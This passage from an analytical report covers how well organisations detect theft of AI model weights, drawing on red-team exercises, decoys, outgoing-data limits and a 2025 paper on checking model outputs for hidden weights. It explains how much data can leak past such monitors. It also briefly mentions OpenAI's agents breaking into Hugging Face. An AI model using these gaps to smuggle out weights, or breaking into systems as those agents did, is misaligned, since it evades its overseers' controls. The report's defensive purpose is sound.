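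In an earlier evaluation, the Interior Department's inspector general had attacked the department's public-facing systems. Staff detected the attacks and responded as agreed, so the inspector general was satisfied and closed the evaluation. A manager who read only that result could have believed the department's detection was good in general.

In 2023 CISA ran a longer test, in which its testers imitated a state's spies at a large federal agency without telling the agency's security staff. For five months the staff did not appear to be investigating the testers, who then announced themselves, as tests of this kind require, and began working with the staff. Before that, a fault in a testing tool had sent 8 gigabytes over the network in one afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not classify the traffic as unusual. At that rate, transferring a terabyte of model weights would take 125 afternoons.

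Some people at the agency had seen signs of the intrusion. Security software had quarantined several of the testers' tools, but staff did not always read its alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd network behaviour without the security team knowing. OpenAI's teams had likewise failed to combine their observations before its agents broke into Hugging Face. An exercise can uncover this kind of failure before a real thief benefits from it, whereas inspecting the monitoring equipment probably would not.

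Financial regulators run such tests regularly. Since 2016, Dutch financial institutions have hired outside firms to imitate sophisticated attackers, according to Hielkema and Kleijmeer. Britain has a similar programme, CBEST. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 assessments in which testers succeeded with 469 separate tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Some of the tested firms were poor at detecting data leaving their networks. The Bank does not publish how many attacks the firms noticed, so outsiders cannot calculate *d* from its results.

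*FY19 Cybersecurity* (2019), from the US Defense Department's testing office, DOT&E, also gives no rate. It draws on nearly 40 assessments of military commands and services and more than 60 tests of systems under development, and reports very few cases in which defenders quickly detected an intrusion and responded effectively. Counting only quick detections is stricter than *d*, which also counts slow discoveries.

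### Testers who are weaker than states

In 2019 DOT&E judged that most of the military's red teams worked at the level of a moderate threat or below, and that none could routinely imitate an advanced state. It warned that such tests could give commanders false confidence. The problem persisted. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reports that in fiscal year 2023 the teams were short of staff and had lost many of their most experienced members.

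A typical military exercise lasts one or two weeks, while RAND estimates that the most capable states can spend several years on one operation. Defenders who notice 30% of staged thefts would therefore presumably notice a smaller share of thefts by states. If states committed half of the real thefts from a developer, and it noticed only 5% of those and 30% of the rest, its overall *d* would be about 0.18. DOT&E now also pays for longer operations, which give testers time to move quietly and find weaknesses that a short exercise would miss.

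Some exercises err in the other direction. The Interior Department's testers started on a machine inside the system, whereas an outsider would first have to break in, and defenders might notice the break-in. Their result is a fair estimate for an insider or an intruder who has already gained that access.

### Decoys, alarms and searches

Exercises measure *d*, and several other measures can raise it. Each helps with some kinds of theft and does little about others.

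| Measure | Theft it would probably reveal | Theft it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy files and credentials | One by an intruder or employee who searches the network for anything valuable | One by an employee who already works with the real weights |
| Limits and alarms on outgoing data | A large copy sent over the network within hours or days | A copy carried out of the building on a drive |
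| Longer log retention | An old theft, once investigators have a reason to look | A theft that nobody has any reason to suspect |
| Searches that assume an intruder is present | One by a spy who has stayed for months without setting off an alarm | One whose traces have already disappeared |

A decoy might be a file named to look like model weights, or a password that opens nothing. Honest users leave it alone, so an alarm from a decoy is much more likely to be real than one triggered by unusual traffic. If an intruder finds ten passwords, two of them decoys, and tries three at random, the chance of trying at least one decoy is 53%.

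A limit on outgoing data can raise *d* even if the thief never exceeds it, because it makes the theft take longer. A thief who can move only 50 gigabytes a day needs 40 days to copy two terabytes. If the developer's other monitoring has a 2% chance of noticing the thief on any one day, the chance over 40 days is 55%. This assumes that each day's chance is independent of the others. If the thief is in a blind spot in the monitoring, a longer theft is no more likely to be noticed.

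Once investigators have found an intruder or received a warning, they can use logs to establish whether anyone copied the weights, but logs do not raise an alarm by themselves. The agency that CISA tested kept its logs for only 60 to 90 days, so by the end of the five-month test it would have lost the records of at least the first two months.

A security team can also search its network on the assumption that someone has already broken in. DOT&E thinks years of its own tests justify this assumption for military networks. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the searchers are good at finding intruders, which a developer can measure by planting harmless traces for them to find. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that an intruder is present. A search that finds nothing real lowers that chance to 6% if the searchers usually find three quarters of planted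 traces, but only to 16% if they usually find a quarter.

### Checking a model's answers for hidden weights

A company that sells access to a model has to send out large amounts of text every day, and someone who controlled the server could hide pieces of the weights in it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check whether the model produced the answers that the server sent.

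The check relies on the fact that a language model's random choices are repeatable. The model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers follow from a starting value called a seed. A second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore choose almost exactly the same tokens. The check has three steps:

1. The company logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of answers and recalculates which token the model should have chosen at each position.
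3. Security staff investigate answers that differ too much.

The match is never perfect, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could have come out differently without any tampering. Hidden information can escape the check only through such choices. A position where the checker would accept two tokens can carry one bit, while one where it would accept only a single token can carry none. If one position in fifty allows two tokens and the rest allow only one, an answer can carry an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with 17 bits for a free choice from a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens.

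Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four openly available Llama and Qwen models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, the check limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise have carried. They estimate that smuggling out a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

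The check's false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 1%, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. If the rate is per token, a million legitimate tokens would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

The 0.5% is a ceiling on undetected leakage, not an estimate of *d*, because nobody staged thefts and counted how many the check caught. A thief would have to either go faster and risk discovery or go slowly and perhaps finish after the developer has replaced the model. The ceiling holds only if the checking server is honest, nobody can alter the logs or predict which answers the server will check, and the weights have no other way out. The method would not reveal a theft through an employee's laptop or a stolen drive.

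The same check also finds ordinary faults in the software that runs the model. A tool that regularly catches bugs would be easier to justify when executives review the budget after a year with no known security incidents.

### Recognising a stolen model in use

An owner may still recognise a stolen or leaked model when somebody offers it to the public. Users recognised Mistral's leaked model by its answers. Rinberg and colleagues describe more formal tests, which send many prompts to a service and compare the pattern of its answers with a reference model's. Researchers developed these tests to check whether a company is running the model it advertises, but an owner could also use them to check whether a suspicious service is running the owner's model.

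An owner can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give unusual answers to a few secret prompts, then check whether another service gives the same answers. If an unrelated model had a one in a thousand chance of giving each planted answer, its chance of matching on three prompts would be one in a billion, provided the prompts were independent. General similarity is weaker evidence of theft, because a model distilled from the owner's answers may resemble the original without containing stolen weights.

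These methods work only if the owner can query the suspected model, so they would not reveal a theft by an intelligence service that kept the model to itself.

### Warnings, evaluators and near misses

The warnings from intelligence agencies discussed earlier could matter most for thefts by states, where the developer's own *d* is probably lowest.

Developers have also begun to let outsiders work inside their companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. These evaluators may learn of incidents that a developer has not made public. But they specialise in testing AI models, not in finding intruders, and they can read only about thefts that the developer has discovered. They could help more by asking for the results of staged thefts.

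Near misses could provide more frequent feedback than thefts do, and learning from them costs less, as van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real point out in *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (2026). During the theft from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, an employee of Deutsche Bank noticed "foundation" misspelled as "fandation" in a payment instruction. The query that followed exposed the fraud and saved about $850 million. The thieves had got past every earlier defence, so an investigator could learn nearly as much from the payments that failed as from those that succeeded.

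Researchers cited by van Steen and colleagues have proposed a confidential reporting system for computer security, modelled on aviation's, with legal protection for companies that report. Companies may be more willing to share near misses than losses, because in a near miss at least one defence worked. In a 2025 study by Schuetz and colleagues, investors valued companies that had narrowly escaped a ransomware attack more highly than companies that had not been attacked. Publicity about stopped attacks might therefore earn security teams some of the credit they don't get for quiet prevention.

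However, the definition of a near miss can cover both luck and good defence. The EU's NIS2 directive, a law on network security, includes any event that could have compromised data or services but was prevented or did not materialise. A developer that did not separate the two might take a lucky escape as proof that its defences work, as many people did in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments. Developers can also report only the near misses that someone notices.

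### What reporting laws cover

Several new laws require AI developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. A theft of weights qualifies only if it results in death or injury, so a developer could discover a theft and have no duty under that law to report it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, and under its code of practice, developers should make a first report on a theft of weights within five days.

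All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a duty to report tells more people about discovered thefts but does not by itself reveal undiscovered ones. In the earlier example, three developers had four clean years each, victims discovered a tenth of thefts, and half of those discovered became public. The probability of the high-risk hypothesis was then 46%. It would be 42% if a law made every discovered theft public, and 29% if victims instead discovered half of all thefts and still published only half of those.

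A reporting duty may give a developer a reason to look less hard for thefts, since it cannot be late in reporting a theft it has not noticed. Audits could offset this incentive, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. If the auditors ask how many staged thefts the defenders noticed, a developer with weak monitoring would have to explain its poor results. But if they check only whether monitoring exists, they could approve a system like the Interior Department's data-loss software, which detected nothing.

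### Whether test results change what organisations do

The best evidence that testing improves defences comes from the US military. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, reports that commands "almost always" do better in later assessments, and that in 2023 defenders at several commands had become better at stopping testers before they reached their goals. DOT&E's staff explain how they got in, help to repair the weaknesses and return to check the repairs. But the red teams had been losing their best people, so part of the improvement may reflect weaker attacks. Testers who got past the outer defences still generally succeeded, and DOT&E has estimated that defences were not improving faster than the abilities of likely adversaries.

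The Interior Department's record in security tests is mixed. Its defences held up in a test of public-facing systems, which Nextgov's *Interior’s Cyber Threat Detection and Defenses are Sufficient, OIG Finds* (2022) describes as an improvement on evaluations in 2015 and 2018. After the inspector general broke into its wireless networks, the department said it had substantially dealt with all the recommendations before the report came out, according to CyberScoop's *The Interior Department OIG clearly had some fun hacking the agency’s Wi-Fi*.

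Other fixes were recorded as complete but had little effect in practice. In 2015 the Interior Department's inspector general recommended that the department stop staff from buying cloud services with purchase cards, because these purchases bypassed security checks. The department issued a ban and the inspector general closed the recommendation, but nobody checked whether the ban worked. The inspector general later found 2,118 card transactions with cloud vendors made from 2016 onwards, before the department began allowing exceptions.

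British banks have undergone such tests for years, yet American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that, according to regulators, the results "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences. This is weaker evidence of inaction than it sounds, because the regulators summarise whichever firms took part that year, and gaps could persist across the industry even if each firm fixed what its own test found. Research on near misses is more discouraging. Van Steen and colleagues note that it consistently finds organisations struggle to turn early warnings into improvements.

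Feedback seems to work best when another test follows. Even then, these cases only show that organisations made repairs. The agency that CISA tested removed more than 30% of its service accounts (accounts that programs use) and rebuilt whole groups of servers, but an organisation can do this without changing its overall security spending.

### Whether alarming results lead to overspending

Executives may read too much into a successful test because it is vivid. If testers reach the weights in ten attempts out of ten, a theft attempt by someone of their ability would probably succeed, but the test doesn't measure how often anyone tries. If there is a 2% chance of a serious attempt in a given year, the chance of theft that year is at most 2%, however easily the testers got in.

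If a theft would cause a loss of $1 billion and its probability before any spending is 2%, the earlier spending curve justifies a budget of about $5 million. A board that took the test as proof that theft was certain would spend about $61 million. The testers may not correct the mistake, particularly if their firm also sells the remedies.

A small exercise can also give a misleading estimate of *d*. Suppose a developer's defenders notice three of ten staged thefts, so it divides the rate of known thefts in its long record by 0.3. If the true *d* is 0.65, the developer will overspend by about $11 million, whereas it would have underspent by only $6 million if it had assumed it knew of every theft. If the true *d* is 0.07, the correction reduces the shortfall from $38 million to $21 million. Because testers are usually weaker than states, the estimate of *d* is more likely to be too high for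 thefts by states, which leads to too little spending.

Red-team reports also tend to lengthen the list of security measures, which Herley argues is hard to shorten. A developer could design some exercises to find measures it does not need. For example, it might stage 20 thefts with an approval rule in force and 20 without it. If the defenders stopped or noticed about as many in both sets, the developer would have some reason to drop the rule. However, 20 tests of each kind could easily be too few to show a moderate benefit, and the rule might still stop a more capable thief.
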